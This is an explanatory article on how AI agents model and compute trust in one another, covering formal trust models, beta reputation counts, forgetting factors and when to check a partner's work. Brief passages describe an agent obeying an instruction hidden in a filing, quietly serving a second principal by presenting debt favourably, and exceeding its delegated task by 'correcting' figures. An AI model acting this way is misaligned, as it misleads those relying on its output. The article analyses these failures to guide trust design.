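# Trust between AI agents: from a shared task to groups, institutions and cultures

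## What does it mean for one AI agent to trust another with a task?

Trust between AI agents is one agent's expectation that another will do a particular piece of work well enough for the first to act on the result. Computer scientists have built formal models of it since the 1990s. They took most of their vocabulary from work on trust between people in philosophy, economics and the study of organisations.

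Kuipers's *Trust and Cooperation* (2022) defines an agent as anything, natural or artificial, that perceives its environment, builds an internal representation of it and acts in pursuit of goals. A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, chooses each step. It reads its instructions and the results so far, calls a tool such as a search engine or a spreadsheet, and repeats this until it judges the job finished. A multi-agent system is a set of agents in one environment. In *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik, 2019), its members can be people, robots or software components.

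Suppose agent A is writing a report on several companies and asks agent B to extract figures, such as revenue and debt, from their filings. Checking a figure against the filing uses 1 unit of money, time or computation. If A skips the check and the figure is wrong, the mistake goes into the report and A loses 10 units. Both agents share the goal of an accurate report. For each figure, A can use what B sends without checking it, check it first, or extract the figure itself.

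### Five places, three beliefs and a threshold

The account that fits this case most closely comes from Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone, two Italian cognitive scientists. Castelfranchi and Falcone (1998), in *Principles of Trust for MAS* (MAS stands for multi-agent systems), analysed trust as a mental state with beliefs and goals as its ingredients, and they called it a bet, because whoever trusts takes a risk. In a later version of the model, Falcone, Piunti and colleagues, in *From Manifesta to Krypta*, write trust as a relation with five places:

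$$\text{Trust}(X, Y, E, \tau, g_X)$$

The trustor X relies on the trustee Y to do a task τ under conditions E, and X wants the task to serve a goal g<sub>X</sub>. In the example, X is A, Y is B, the task is to extract certain figures from certain filings, and the goal is an accurate report. E covers the state of the filings, B's tools and the time available.

The task and the goal need to be treated separately. B could copy every company's total revenue correctly and still fail to meet A's goal, because the report needed only revenue from continuing operations.

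Besides having a goal, the trustor holds three beliefs. It believes that Y *can* do the task because it has the skill and know-how. It believes that Y *will* do it, which for Falcone and colleagues includes persistence and availability as well as willingness. It also believes that outside conditions permit success. So A believes that B can tell thousands from millions in a balance sheet, that B will go through all the filings rather than stop at the third, and that the filings are legible and current. Conditions can spoil the work by changing an action's result, as when B accurately copies a number from a filing that the company has since corrected. They can also change the action itself, as when a bad scan forces B to guess at digits it would normally read.

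Each belief comes in degrees. The model combines them into a single degree of trust, DoT, and X trusts Y with the task when that degree passes a threshold σ, which depends on how much the goal is worth to X:

$$DoT_{X,Y,\tau,E} > \sigma$$

A's possible losses suggest where σ should lie. Suppose A loses 10 if it uses a wrong figure and 1 whenever it checks a figure, and that a check catches every error. With an unchecked figure, A's average loss is 10 times the chance that the figure is wrong, so A does better to rely on B only if a figure has more than a 0.9 chance of being right. If A lost 100 from an error, the threshold would be 0.99, and A might have to stop trusting B even though B was just as good as before. Where X has several candidates, the model has X give the task to the one with the highest degree of trust, though even that degree can fall short of σ.

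Huang and colleagues turned this theory into a formal logic with probabilities, in which a statement such as "A will eventually trust B, with probability at least p, to get the task done" has an exact meaning. They treat competence and disposition separately and add dependence, which is strong if A needs B and weak if A could manage alone but does better with B. For example, if A has little trust in B but can read filings itself, it loses only some time, whereas if only B has access to the filings, A has no good option. An agent's beliefs depend on its whole history, and Huang and colleagues proved that in general no algorithm can decide whether a system satisfies a formula of their logic. Restricted versions of the problem do have solutions, and some are practical.

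In this model, a "belief" need only be a stored estimate that changes with evidence and affects what A does next. Whether such an estimate amounts to trust is disputed, as discussed below.

### Definitions that begin from temptation, and one that does not

*Trust in multi-agent systems* (Ramchurn, Huynh and Jennings, 2004) gives the standard survey definition in computer science, which is quite different. It defines trust as a belief that the other party will do what it says it will, or will reciprocate, "given an opportunity to defect to get higher payoffs". Huang and colleagues illustrate such an opportunity with a simple game. Alice has 10 dollars and Bob has 5. If Alice invests her money with Bob, he can turn the 15 dollars into 40, then either split it equally or keep it all. A self-interested Bob keeps it all. Alice foresees this and doesn't invest, so they stay at 10 and 5, although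 both would prefer 20 each.

Unlike Bob, B gains nothing from a wrong figure, so on a strict reading of Ramchurn and colleagues' definition, A has nothing to trust it about. The definition makes sense for the open networks they had in mind, where agents represent different owners, each looks after its own payoff, and a seller can deliver shoddy goods, leave, and come back under a new name. Motive is the natural worry in those networks, but in a team with one goal the worry is performance, most of which the definition leaves out because it covers only cases where an agent is tempted to cheat.

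*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust between people in organisations as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, in the expectation that the party will do something that matters to the trustor. This definition does not require temptation. In Huang and colleagues' restatement, the willingness holds whether or not the trustor can monitor or control the other party. Three qualities make a trustee trustworthy: ability in the relevant domain, benevolence towards the trustor, and integrity, meaning adherence to principles that the trustor finds acceptable. Ability concerns whether the trustee can do the task, while benevolence and integrity concern whether it will. Separating benevolence from integrity is useful for A and B, because a common goal gives B something like benevolence but not integrity. B may want the report to be good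 and still fill a gap with a plausible guess.

Mayer and colleagues also allow for the trustor's own propensity to trust. In the example, this is A's general trust, its default expectation about agents it knows nothing specific about. Mayer and Davis distinguish trust from the risks it leads a trustor to actually take. A might be entirely willing to use B's figures unchecked but still check them because its client insists.

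The political theorist Russell Hardin summarised the common structure as "A trusts B to do X", a formula quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*. It reflects the fact that people rarely trust anyone without qualification. Kearns (2022), in *Contextual Trust*, an undergraduate thesis at Stanford, argues that even these three places are too few. A friend of his from England, who had earned an American driving licence in a quiet suburb, borrowed Kearns's car and drove the wrong way down a one-way street in San Francisco. Kearns still lends him the car in the suburb. He can't answer "Do you trust him to drive your car?" without knowing where, so he adds context as a fourth place. Castelfranchi and Falcone's E plays much the same role, which is a reason to prefer their longer formula to Hardin's, since an agent that is reliable on clean annual reports may be unreliable on scanned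 ones from 1987.

### What can go wrong when the goal is shared

The simplest failure is incompetence. For example, B misses the line "in thousands" at the top of a table, so every figure comes out a thousand times too small.

Misunderstanding is harder to detect. For example, A may want revenue for the financial year, but B supplies it for the calendar year. B has done the task perfectly as it understood it, so the fault lies in τ, because the two agents have different tasks in mind. A's 1-unit check may not catch the error, since B's figure matches one in the filing.

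A well-disposed partner can also do too much. *Trust and Antitrust* (Baier, 1986), the starting point for most of the recent philosophical discussion, describes a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better in purple and begins to paint it. He means well, but he is untrustworthy as a babysitter because he has taken charge of more than the parents entrusted to him. B would make the same mistake if it "corrected" a figure that looked odd, or converted everything into dollars without being asked. Trust leaves the trustee some discretion, and B has to recognize where that discretion ends.

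In Falcone and colleagues' model, weak effort falls under "will", which has little to do with loyalty. Their simulation, set among doctors, sorts agents into six dispositions (cautious, careful, available, impulsive, distracted and reluctant) and scores them out of 100 for caution, attention and availability. A careful agent scores at least 90 for attention and a distracted one at most 40. None of the six types wishes the trustor harm, but their differences still affect how well the work turns out. A language-model agent that reads the first table in a filing but skips the notes counts as distracted.

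Compromise is worse, because B's past record is no longer a guide to how it will behave. Someone might hide a sentence in a filing that B takes for an instruction, or tamper with the tool B uses to open files. An outsider then steers B's output, even though the record correctly shows that B was able and willing the day before. Falcone and colleagues explicitly exclude deception from their model, which assumes that an agent's outward signs may be imprecise but always give some real clue to what it is like inside. A compromised B that looks exactly like the old one violates that assumption.

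Finally, B may also act for another principal, meaning another person or organisation. If one of the companies is a client of B's operator, B may have instructions to present that company's debt favourably. A and B then never fully shared a goal, and B has the "opportunity to defect" that Ramchurn and colleagues describe. Their definition is therefore still useful within a team, since A can seldom be certain that B has no other goals.

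All of these can leave A with the same wrong number, but they need different remedies. Clearer instructions fix a misunderstanding but don't help when B is serving a second principal, and a more capable B would serve that principal better.

### Trustworthiness, reliance, cooperation, reputation

A's trust in B is an attitude, while B's trustworthiness is its actual ability and disposition, whatever A believes about them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes trust that is justified, such as by good evidence, from trust that is well-grounded, meaning the trustee is in fact trustworthy. If B has delivered five hundred correct figures and an update broke its table reader last night, A's trust this morning is justified but not well-grounded. A can aim at most for calibrated trust, which matches the evidence and leads A to rely on B to a degree that suits what is at stake.

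A relies on B when it acts as if B's figures were right. The philosopher Richard Holton, quoted in the encyclopedia, says that to rely on something one need only plan on its happening, which one can do despite doubts. With five minutes left before a deadline, A may use figures it thinks are as likely to be wrong as right. Baier gives the example of a local shop where someone has poisoned food on the shelves. Customers may still have to buy their food there because they have nowhere else to go. As Baier puts it, "We can still rely where we no longer trust." A can also trust B without relying on it, as when A trusts B completely but has no work for it.

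According to the encyclopedia, past some point, the more a trustor monitors and constrains another agent, the less it trusts that agent. Kearns gives the extreme case from computer security, where "zero trust" networks follow the maxim "never trust, always verify" and give a device minimal permissions until it passes strong authentication checks. Experimenters have therefore used a drop in checking as a sign that trust has grown, although a trustor may also stop checking when checks require too many resources.

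Cooperation is two or more agents acting together for a common purpose. Kuipers uses the word only for agents that can choose, which excludes internet nodes, since they just pass data along by maintaining tables of reachable neighbours. He holds that voluntary cooperation requires trust, because a partner might contribute too little or take too much. A credible threat of punishment removes that risk, so agents can cooperate without trusting each other. A and B can work together this way for years if a supervisor program does the work of rechecking every figure.

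An agent's reputation is the opinion a community holds of it. Falcone and colleagues list four grounds on which agent A might trust agent B: A's own experience of B, inference from the kind of agent B appears to be, recommendations from individuals, and B's reputation. Reputation is evidence about B, and A can reject it. B may have a poor reputation for legal summaries, for example, but have served A well on balance sheets.

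### Whether machines trust or only rely

Many philosophers would deny that A trusts B in any sense. Baier holds that to trust someone is to count on their good will, so a person who trusts can be betrayed, while one who merely relies on someone can only be disappointed. Immanuel Kant, for example, kept such regular habits that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, Baier writes, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they were counting only on his habit.

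The test seems to fail twice when applied to A and B. On the usual view of software, B has no good will, only more or less dependable output, and A cannot resent B for getting a figure wrong. Durante (2010), in *What Is the Model of Trust for Multi-agent Systems?*, describes the resulting dispute. One side holds that only reliance applies to artificial agents. As Durante reconstructs its case, this side puts an absolute value on predictability and regards a human relation as necessary for trust. The other side drops the human relation and treats trust as a matter of what an agent does and does not control.

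Baier's distinction is also open to question among humans. Holton pointed out that a confidence trickster relies on his victim's good will without trusting the victim. And we trust strangers whose good will we have no particular reason to count on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports both objections. It also describes parents who lend a teenager the car, half expecting trouble, in the hope that being trusted will teach responsibility. If the teenager misbehaves, the parents will be disappointed but arguably not betrayed.

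One way to argue that machines can trust is to define trust by its function. In *Trust*, Castelfranchi and Falcone (2020) hold that trust applies to instruments and technologies as well as to people, and in 1998 they had already treated reliance on tools as its most basic, non-social form. Under a functional definition, a programmer can specify A's trust in B and an experimenter can measure it. Critics answer that such accounts explain trust as an assessment of risk and don't try to distinguish it from reliance. Mariarosaria Taddeo, a philosopher who modelled trust among artificial agents, partly conceded the point. Kearns reports that Taddeo chose the name "e-trust" because her purely rational agents lack the attitudes that complicate trust among people.

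The philosophers Jeff Buechner and Herman Tavani give a more ambitious answer. *A Revision of the Buechner–Tavani Model of Digital Trust* (2020) restates their five conditions for A to trust B: (1) A has a normative expectation that B will do something, meaning A expects it *of* B and would count a failure as a fault; (2) B is responsible for doing it; (3) A is disposed to expect that B will act responsibly; (4) A could be mistaken; and (5) on this basis A develops a disposition to trust B. Buechner and Tavani saw that responsibility is the obstacle for software, and they got around it with default trust, an idea from the moral philosopher Margaret Urban Walker. Passengers on a subway platform do not know one another, yet each expects the rest to leave enough room and would blame anyone who shoved. The expectation applies to whoever is there, a "generic individual", and Buechner and Tavani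 allow that individual to be an artificial agent, for instance in an online financial transaction.

One objection is that we only predict what software will do, as we predict that dough will rise, without blaming it if it doesn't. *A Revision of the Buechner–Tavani Model of Digital Trust* answers that in a zone of default trust, people do hold normative expectations of generic participants, including artificial ones. That is plausible as a description of people, but it gives less support to the idea that A can trust, because A would have to hold such expectations itself. The paper also requires a trustor to trust itself and to have a substantial self, which is more than a chain of connected mental states. It leaves to further work how artificial agents could meet that requirement without a computational version of such a self.

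The functional definition is enough for A's decision, because A loses 10 from an error whether or not anybody resents it. Task trust can then mean a trustor's expectation, strong enough to act on, that a given trustee will do a given task under given conditions, with no claim about feelings on either side. But part of Baier's distinction carries over to software. If B succeeds only because it copies whatever is in the row labelled "revenue", A relies on B as Kant's neighbours relied on him, and the arrangement fails when a company renames the row. A partner that worked towards A's goal would look for the figure under its new name, or tell A that it could not find one. A can test for this difference in behaviour.

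### When the trustee is not a single agent

Suppose A has the same report and goal, but Y is now a team that handles the filings. B extracts the figures, a second agent converts currencies, and a third assembles the table. "Can" has to cover how the members' work fits together, because three able agents will produce a bad table if B reports figures in thousands and the second agent reads them as units. "Will" is harder to apply to a team, because philosophers disagree about whether a group has dispositions beyond those of its members.

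Suppose instead that A gets its figures through a marketplace that admits only extraction agents that pass a test and expels those that make too many errors. A need not know which agent did the work. The rules and their enforcement, which were part of E when A was judging B, now take the place of Y, and B is whichever agent fills the role. The task also changes from extracting figures to keeping the extractors up to standard. "Can" now concerns whether the rules catch bad work, and "will" whether anyone applies them. Ramchurn and colleagues call this system-level trust and distinguish it from individual-level trust. In an open-outcry auction, for example, bidders need not judge whether the auctioneer is honest about the bids, because everyone hears them and he cannot alter them. Walker gives the example of a stranded airline passenger, who can resent the company without resenting any employee.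 She calls the passenger's earlier trust in the company diffuse.

Trust in a culture doesn't even require an organisation. Suppose the agents in a large population normally flag any figure they are unsure of. A receives a table with no flags from an agent it has never met, and takes the figures to be solid. Kuipers gives a human example, in which a driver goes through a green light at speed because other drivers, none of whom she knows, stop at red. Legal scholars attribute most such conduct to voluntary compliance with norms and comparatively little to the threat of penalties. Y is now any member of the population. "Can" means that members know the norm, and "will" means that they keep to it when nobody is looking. Nobody assigned them the task of flagging, so τ is only a pattern of conduct that A has come to count on.

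## How can an agent compute its trust from a partner's record?

To compare its trust in B with a threshold, A needs a number, which it can compute from B's record on earlier jobs. One approach is to write a formula that combines the factors a sensible agent would consider. Another treats each past job as a trial with an unknown chance of success and estimates that chance.

### Marsh's formula

Stephen Marsh, a computer scientist, took the first approach in 1994. His model has three kinds of trust, each a number from −1 up to but not including +1. Basic trust is an agent's overall disposition to trust, formed by all its past experience, and it serves as a default expectation about strangers. Marsh uses "general trust" to mean one agent's trust in another, apart from any particular situation. Situational trust is one agent's trust in another in a specific situation. For example, Marsh trusted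 his brother to drive him to the airport but not to fly the plane.

A value of 0 may mean only that two agents have just met, while a negative value means distrust, which normally comes from bad experience. Marsh excluded +1 because an agent with complete trust would no longer consider evidence, and he did not count that as trust.

The agent x computes its situational trust in y, for a situation α, by multiplying three numbers:

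$$T_x(y,\alpha) = U_x(\alpha) \times I_x(\alpha) \times \widehat{T}_x(y)$$

U is the utility that x expects from the situation, between −1 and +1. I is the situation's importance to x, between 0 and 1. Marsh illustrates the difference with a game of dice in Las Vegas, where winning would have enormous utility but the game has negligible importance because nobody can reasonably expect to win. The last term is an estimate of general trust, which x bases on how much it trusted y in similar past situations. An optimist takes the highest of those values, a pessimist the lowest and a realist the mean.

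The agent cooperates if its situational trust exceeds a cooperation threshold:

$$\text{Threshold}_x(\alpha) = \frac{\text{perceived risk}}{\text{perceived competence} + \widehat{T}_x(y)} \times I_x(\alpha)$$

Suppose A's trust in B was 0.9, 0.85 and 0.5 on three similar jobs. A is a realist, so it uses their average, 0.75, as its estimate. If the report has a utility of 0.8 and an importance of 0.9, A's situational trust is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.54. With a perceived risk of 0.6 and a perceived competence of 0.8, the threshold is 0.6 / (0.8 + 0.75) × 0.9, or about 0.35. A's situational trust is above the threshold, so A relies on B. A pessimist with the same history would use the lowest value, 0.5. Its situational trust would be 0.36 and its threshold about 0.42, so it would not rely on B.

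The multiplication gives a misleading result when two of the terms are negative, because their product is positive. Suppose agent A distrusts another agent, D, at −0.5, and expects a job to harm A, with a utility of −0.5. If the importance is 0.9, the product is +0.225, so A trusts D with a harmful job. Marsh called this result Machiavellian. Multiplying fractions also makes them smaller, so a utility and a general trust of 0.5 each give at most 0.25.

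The threshold can fail more badly. Suppose A rates D's competence at only 0.2 and its trust in D is −0.7. The bottom of the fraction is then −0.5, and with the same risk and importance as before, the threshold is −1.08. For a job with a utility of 0.8, A's situational trust in D is about −0.50. That exceeds −1.08, so A gives D the job despite distrusting it and doubting its competence. Marsh noticed that negative sums produce nonsense and considered taking trust back out of the threshold, but that would raise D's threshold to 2.7, which no level of trust can reach.

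Importance does not affect the decision as long as it is above zero, because it multiplies both the trust and the threshold and so cancels out. Marsh also offered a version for urgent jobs in which importance does affect the decision, because the threshold falls as importance rises.

A also can't compare a situational trust of 0.54 with its threshold of 0.9, because the two numbers measure different things. Marsh informally describes situational trust as the probability that x acts as if it trusts y, weighted by utility and importance, whereas A's threshold applies to the chance that a figure is right. *TRAVOS* (Teacy, Patel and colleagues, 2006) describes models with hand-crafted formulas as somewhat ad hoc and estimates that chance directly.

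### Counting successes and failures

*The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) gives the simplest way to estimate trust from a partner's record. Jøsang and Ismail designed it for online marketplaces, where buyers and sellers rate each other, but the mathematics works equally well for one agent's private record of another.

Let p be the chance that B gets a figure right. A doesn't know p, so before it has any evidence it treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If each figure is an independent trial, the probability of r good and s bad outcomes is proportional to p<sup>r</sup>(1 − p)<sup>s</sup>. By Bayes' rule, the same expression, rescaled so that the area under its curve is 1, describes how likely A should now think each value of p to be. Statisticians call this curve a beta distribution with parameters r + 1 and s + 1. A's trust is its average:

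$$E[p] = \frac{\int_0^1 p^{\,r+1}(1-p)^{s}\,dp}{\int_0^1 p^{\,r}(1-p)^{s}\,dp} = \frac{r+1}{r+s+2}$$

The last step uses the integral of p<sup>a</sup>(1 − p)<sup>b</sup> from 0 to 1, which is a! b! / (a + b + 1)!. The average is also the chance that B's next figure is right, so A can compare it directly with 0.9.

If B has delivered 8 good figures and 2 bad ones, A's trust is 9/12, or 0.75. After 18 good figures and no bad ones, it is 19/20, or 0.95. With no record, it is 0.5. The formula adds one success and one failure to the actual record, so a short perfect record doesn't produce certainty. B needs nine good figures to raise A's trust above 0.9 if it delivers no bad ones, and eighteen if it delivers one.

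A can start from a value other than 0.5. Teacy and colleagues point out that the Bayesian approach can use other prior information, which helps most when a trustor has seen little of a trustee. If extraction agents in general get about nine figures in ten right, A might begin with parameters of 9 and 1 instead of 1 and 1. B's 8 good and 2 bad figures would then give 17/20, or 0.85. This is one way to give A's general trust a precise role. It matters a great deal at first, and B's own record gradually outweighs it.

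The counts don't have to be whole numbers either. Jøsang and Ismail let a partly satisfactory transaction add 0.5 to r and 0.5 to s, and they let valuable transactions weigh more than trivial ones. A could give a company's revenue a weight of 10 and its number of offices a weight of 1. But then the result no longer estimates the share of figures B gets right. A single revenue figure also counts as ten observations, which makes the record look longer than it is.

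### The same average from different records

A partner with two good figures and no bad ones gets a trust of 3/4, the same 0.75 as a partner with 8 good and 2 bad. For a single figure with fixed costs, equal trust is right, since the chance of an error is the same in both cases. But A has learned more about the second partner, so a new mistake would lower A's trust in that partner only to 0.69, compared with 0.60 for the first.

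Teacy and colleagues measure this difference with a second number, confidence. It is the probability that the trustee's true success rate lies within a chosen margin ε of the estimate. If t is the trust value, confidence is the share of the beta curve's area between t − ε and t + ε:

$$\gamma = \frac{\int_{t-\varepsilon}^{t+\varepsilon} p^{\,r}(1-p)^{s}\,dp}{\int_0^1 p^{\,r}(1-p)^{s}\,dp}$$

*Coping with Inaccurate Reputation Sources* (Teacy, Patel and colleagues, 2005), an earlier account of the model, illustrates the measure with a margin of 0.1. For both of A's partners, confidence is then the probability that the true rate lies between 0.65 and 0.85. With 2 good outcomes and 0 bad, the curve is proportional to p², so confidence is 0.85³ − 0.65³ = 0.614 − 0.275, or about 0.34. With 8 good and 2 bad, the same calculation on p<sup>8</sup>(1 − p)² gives 0.58.

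| Good | Bad | Trust | Confidence (margin 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.34 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| 74 | 24 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| 18 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

More evidence generally raises confidence, but a surprise can lower it. If the partner with 18 good figures makes its first mistake, A's confidence drops from 0.95 to 0.92 because the curve spreads out.

In TRAVOS, a trustor whose confidence is below a set minimum asks other agents about their experience with the trustee, and has to allow for false reports. A could also give the partner more work and check it. Low confidence doesn't necessarily make a partner a worse choice. The newcomer with two correct figures has a 0.27 chance of a true success rate above 0.9, while the partner with 8 good and 2 bad has a 0.09 chance. If A wants a partner to rely on for years, the newcomer is the better one to try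 out, even though A knows less about it.

### When the partner changes

A long record makes trust too slow to fall if B changes. Suppose B gets 18 figures right, then an update breaks its table reader and every later figure is wrong. After five errors, the beta formula still gives a trust of 19/25, or 0.76.

Jøsang and Ismail deal with this by letting old evidence fade. Before adding each new outcome, A multiplies both of its counts by a forgetting factor λ between 0 and 1:

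$$r_{\text{new}} = \lambda\, r_{\text{old}} + r_{\text{latest}}, \qquad s_{\text{new}} = \lambda\, s_{\text{old}} + s_{\text{latest}}$$

When λ = 1, A forgets nothing, and when λ = 0, it remembers only the latest outcome. A needs to store only two numbers, however long the history.

Take λ = 0.8. After 18 correct figures, r is about 4.91 instead of 18, and s is 0, so A's trust is 5.91/6.91, or 0.86. When the first error arrives, r shrinks to 0.8 × 4.91 = 3.93 and s becomes 1, which gives 4.93/6.93, or 0.71. With further errors, the two versions move apart:

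| Errors in a row after 18 good figures | Trust, λ = 1 | Trust, λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 0.37 |

The faster reaction is useful if B really has broken. But a sound partner may still get 5 figures in 100 wrong, and with λ = 0.8 a single mistake lowers A's trust in it by 0.15. The partner then needs five correct figures in a row to bring A's trust back above 0.80.

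Forgetting also limits how high trust can go. Jøsang and Ismail tested a sequence of 25 good ratings followed by 25 bad ones and found that with a low λ the score settled sooner but at a less extreme value. This happens because r can never exceed 1/(1 − λ). With λ = 0.8 that limit is 5, so trust can't rise above 6/7, or about 0.86, even if B never makes a mistake. If A needs trust above 0.9 before it stops checking B's figures, it will never stop. To pass 0.9, A needs a λ above 0.875. To pass 0.99, the threshold when an error costs 100, it needs a λ of about 0.99, which makes it slow to notice a real breakdown.

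Jøsang and Ismail advise setting λ according to how quickly the partner is likely to change. This suits gradual change better than the sudden change that comes with a software update. If A knows that B has a new version, A can cut both counts then and keep λ high otherwise. TRAVOS has no forgetting factor. It assumes that a partner's behaviour stays the same, an assumption that Teacy and colleagues themselves call unsafe in many cases.

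### What the counts take for granted

A can tell whether a figure is right only by checking it. Suppose A has checked ten of B's figures and found 8 good and 2 bad. If A then records the next 90 as good because nobody complained, its trust in B rises from 0.75 to 0.97 without new evidence. It is safer to leave unchecked figures out of the record. Even then, A's choice of what to check can distort the record. If A checks only odd-looking figures, it will find a higher error rate than B's usual one. And if A stops giving B work after a failure, A's estimate stays the same even if B has since improved.

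The beta formula also assumes independent trials. If B misses the words "in thousands" above a table of ten figures, A records ten failures, although B made one mistake. *MITRA* (Staab and Muller, 2010), a general framework for comparing trust models, describes the related problem of overlapping evidence. If A adds a colleague's tally to its own, and both tallies cover the same ten figures, A's confidence rises although it has no new evidence.

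Staab and Muller also warn that a trustor that doesn't understand what caused a failure may take an excusable one as evidence of untrustworthiness. For example, B may have misread a digit because the scan was illegible. An agent with perfect skill would have had the same trouble, so the error isn't evidence against B.

A single tally makes sense only if the jobs are alike. Teacy and colleagues assume that a trustee's obligations are similar, and recommend assessing it separately for different ones. B's record of 8 good and 2 bad might consist of eight correct figures from digital filings and two wrong ones from scans. Separate tallies give 0.90 for digital filings and 0.25 for scans, so the overall 0.75 is too low for the first and too high for the second. But splitting the record leaves less evidence in each tally. Staab and Muller list five facets of context that could matter (time, outside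 conditions, the type of task, the contract and the source of the information), and an agent that kept a separate record for every combination would soon have hardly any evidence in each.

TRAVOS also records every outcome as either a success or a failure, which its designers admit is a simplification. It is the easiest of these assumptions to relax. The Dirichlet distribution generalises the beta distribution from two outcomes to any number, so A could keep separate counts for correct figures, rounding errors and plainly wrong figures.

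### When two agents produce one result

Now suppose B extracts the figures, another agent, C, converts them into dollars, and A sees only the finished tables. Of ten tables, eight are right and two are wrong. If A counts both failures against both agents, its trust in each is 0.75. If it counts half of each failure against each agent, its trust in each is 0.82. But if C made no mistakes, A's trust in C should be 11/12, or 0.92, and its trust in B should be 0.75.

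A can't determine which agent is responsible for the errors by collecting more tables from the same pair. If a table is right only when both agents do their part, and they err independently, its chance of being right is B's success rate multiplied by C's. A joint rate of 0.8 fits equally well with a perfect C and a B that succeeds 80% of the time, the reverse, or two agents that each succeed about 89% of the time. A can learn more by changing the pairing. If B works with another converter and all their tables come out right, A has more reason to suspect C, provided that B works equally well with either partner.

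The multiplication can itself be wrong for a team. C might notice and repair some of B's mistakes, so the tables can be good even when B's extraction is bad. When a table fails only because B and C used different units, the failure doesn't fit well in either agent's tally.

Akbari, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *A Factor Graph Model of Trust for a Collaborative Multi-Agent System*, argue that methods which estimate trust one agent at a time often do poorly in cooperative settings because they mostly treat the agents as independent. They instead use a factor graph, a network that connects unknown quantities to "factors", which are functions that score how well certain values fit a constraint or an observation. The most probable combination of values is the one that gives the largest product of all the factors. In their model, the unknowns are the paths of several robots. Some factors concern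 one robot, such as the smoothness of its path and its distance from obstacles. The trust factors connect pairs of robots and cover safe distance, similar acceleration and whether a robot's reported path matches where it actually is.

In one simulation, four robots crossed an intersection without traffic lights. Without the safe-distance factor, two of the robots came within the 10-centimetre limit. With it, every pair kept clear. In another run, one robot gave false information about its path 40% of the time, and the others kept almost twice as far away from it. This shows that a trust estimate can shape a joint plan, at least with four robots in a small arena. It doesn't show how to divide blame, because the robots could identify the unreliable one by comparing each report with the sender's observed position.

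A factor graph can represent A's problem as well. The unknowns are B's and C's success rates, and each finished table adds a factor that connects them. Suppose A has separate records from earlier work, 18 good and 0 bad for B and 8 good and 2 bad for C, so its trust is 0.95 in B and 0.75 in C. A table then has a 0.95 × 0.75 = 0.7125 chance of being right and a 0.2875 chance of being wrong. If a table is wrong, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.05/0.2875, or 0.17, that B made a mistake, and of 0.25/0.2875, or 0.87, that C did. These add up to more than 1 because both may have made mistakes.

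A can add these fractions to its counts. B's record gains 0.17 of a failure and 0.83 of a success, and C's gains 0.87 of a failure and 0.13 of a success. Trust in B falls slightly, from 0.95 to 0.94, while trust in C falls from 0.75 to 0.70. For this first failure, the averages match Bayes' rule exactly. After that, fractional counts are an approximation, because they lose the connection between the two agents that the graph preserves. Suppose A later finds that C's conversion was correct. B must then have made the mistake, so trust in B should fall to 0.90 and trust in C should rise to 0.77. If A has kept the factor, it can make both corrections from that one check.

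This method favours agents with good records. C took most of the blame because A already trusted it less, and C will take a larger share next time because its score is now lower. If neither agent had a record, each would have had the same 0.67 probability of being at fault, and A would have learned nothing about which one to replace. To find out, A has to look at what B handed over before C started work on it.

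## When should an agent rely on a partner and when should it check?

A's threshold of 0.9 is one case of a general rule. Let q be the chance that a figure from B is right, c the cost of a check that finds and repairs every error, and L the loss from an unnoticed error. Relying on B is cheaper than checking when (1 − q)L < c, or

$$q > 1 - \frac{c}{L}$$

In the example, c is 1 and L is 10. At a trust of 0.75, A loses 2.5 on average by using a figure without checking it. This is more than c, so A should check. At a trust of 0.95, the average loss is 0.5, which is less than c, so A should use the figure without checking.

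### Checks that cost more or catch less

Finding an error may not repair it. Suppose A has to extract each wrong figure again, which costs 3 and always gives the right figure. Checking then costs 1 + 3(1 − q) on average, while doing the work without B costs 3. A should rely on B if q is above 0.86 and check B's work if q is between 0.33 and 0.86. If q is lower, A should do the work itself, because after checking it would have to redo most of the figures.

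*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) finds the same three kinds of behaviour in a model of human workers who can hand tasks to an AI system. The workers also choose how carefully to check, and each extra unit of effort catches fewer additional errors. The best choice can change abruptly with a worker's skill at spotting errors, so two workers with almost equal skill may behave quite differently. A worker may also check less than the employer would like, because the employer loses more from a mistake. If A loses 10 from an error but A's client loses 100, A will stop checking at a trust of 0.9, although the client would want it to continue until 0.99.

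Checks also miss some errors. A check that catches a share d of all errors prevents an average loss of d(1 − q)L, so the threshold becomes 1 − c/(dL). If the check catches half of all errors, A should rely on B at any trust above 0.8, and if it catches a tenth, A should never check. A should therefore check less when its check is weaker, even though more errors will reach the report.

This matters for language-model agents because they often check each other's work. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) notes that a second language model and a simulator are both fallible checkers, and describes an alternative used by a robot planner called KnowNo. A language model scores each possible next action for how likely it is to be correct. The designers set a cut-off score in advance, using example instructions whose correct actions they know. If only one action passes the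 cut-off, the robot does it. Otherwise, it asks for help. This limits the risk of failure without a check on every action, as long as the examples resemble the robot's real instructions. A could set a cut-off for B's confidence scores in the same way, using filings it has already checked.

### When information has no value

The value of information is how much a result is expected to improve a decision. For A, it is the average loss from the best choice it can make now, minus the average loss from the best choice it could make after seeing the result. A test is worth buying only if this difference exceeds the test's price.

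Suppose B has delivered 18 good figures and no bad ones, so A's trust is 0.95. Before the next figure, A could give B a test question to which A already knows the answer. If B gets it right, A's trust rises to 20/21, or 0.952. If B gets it wrong, A's trust falls to 19/21, or 0.905. Both values are above 0.9, so A will use the next figure unchecked whatever the result, and the test has no value for that decision.

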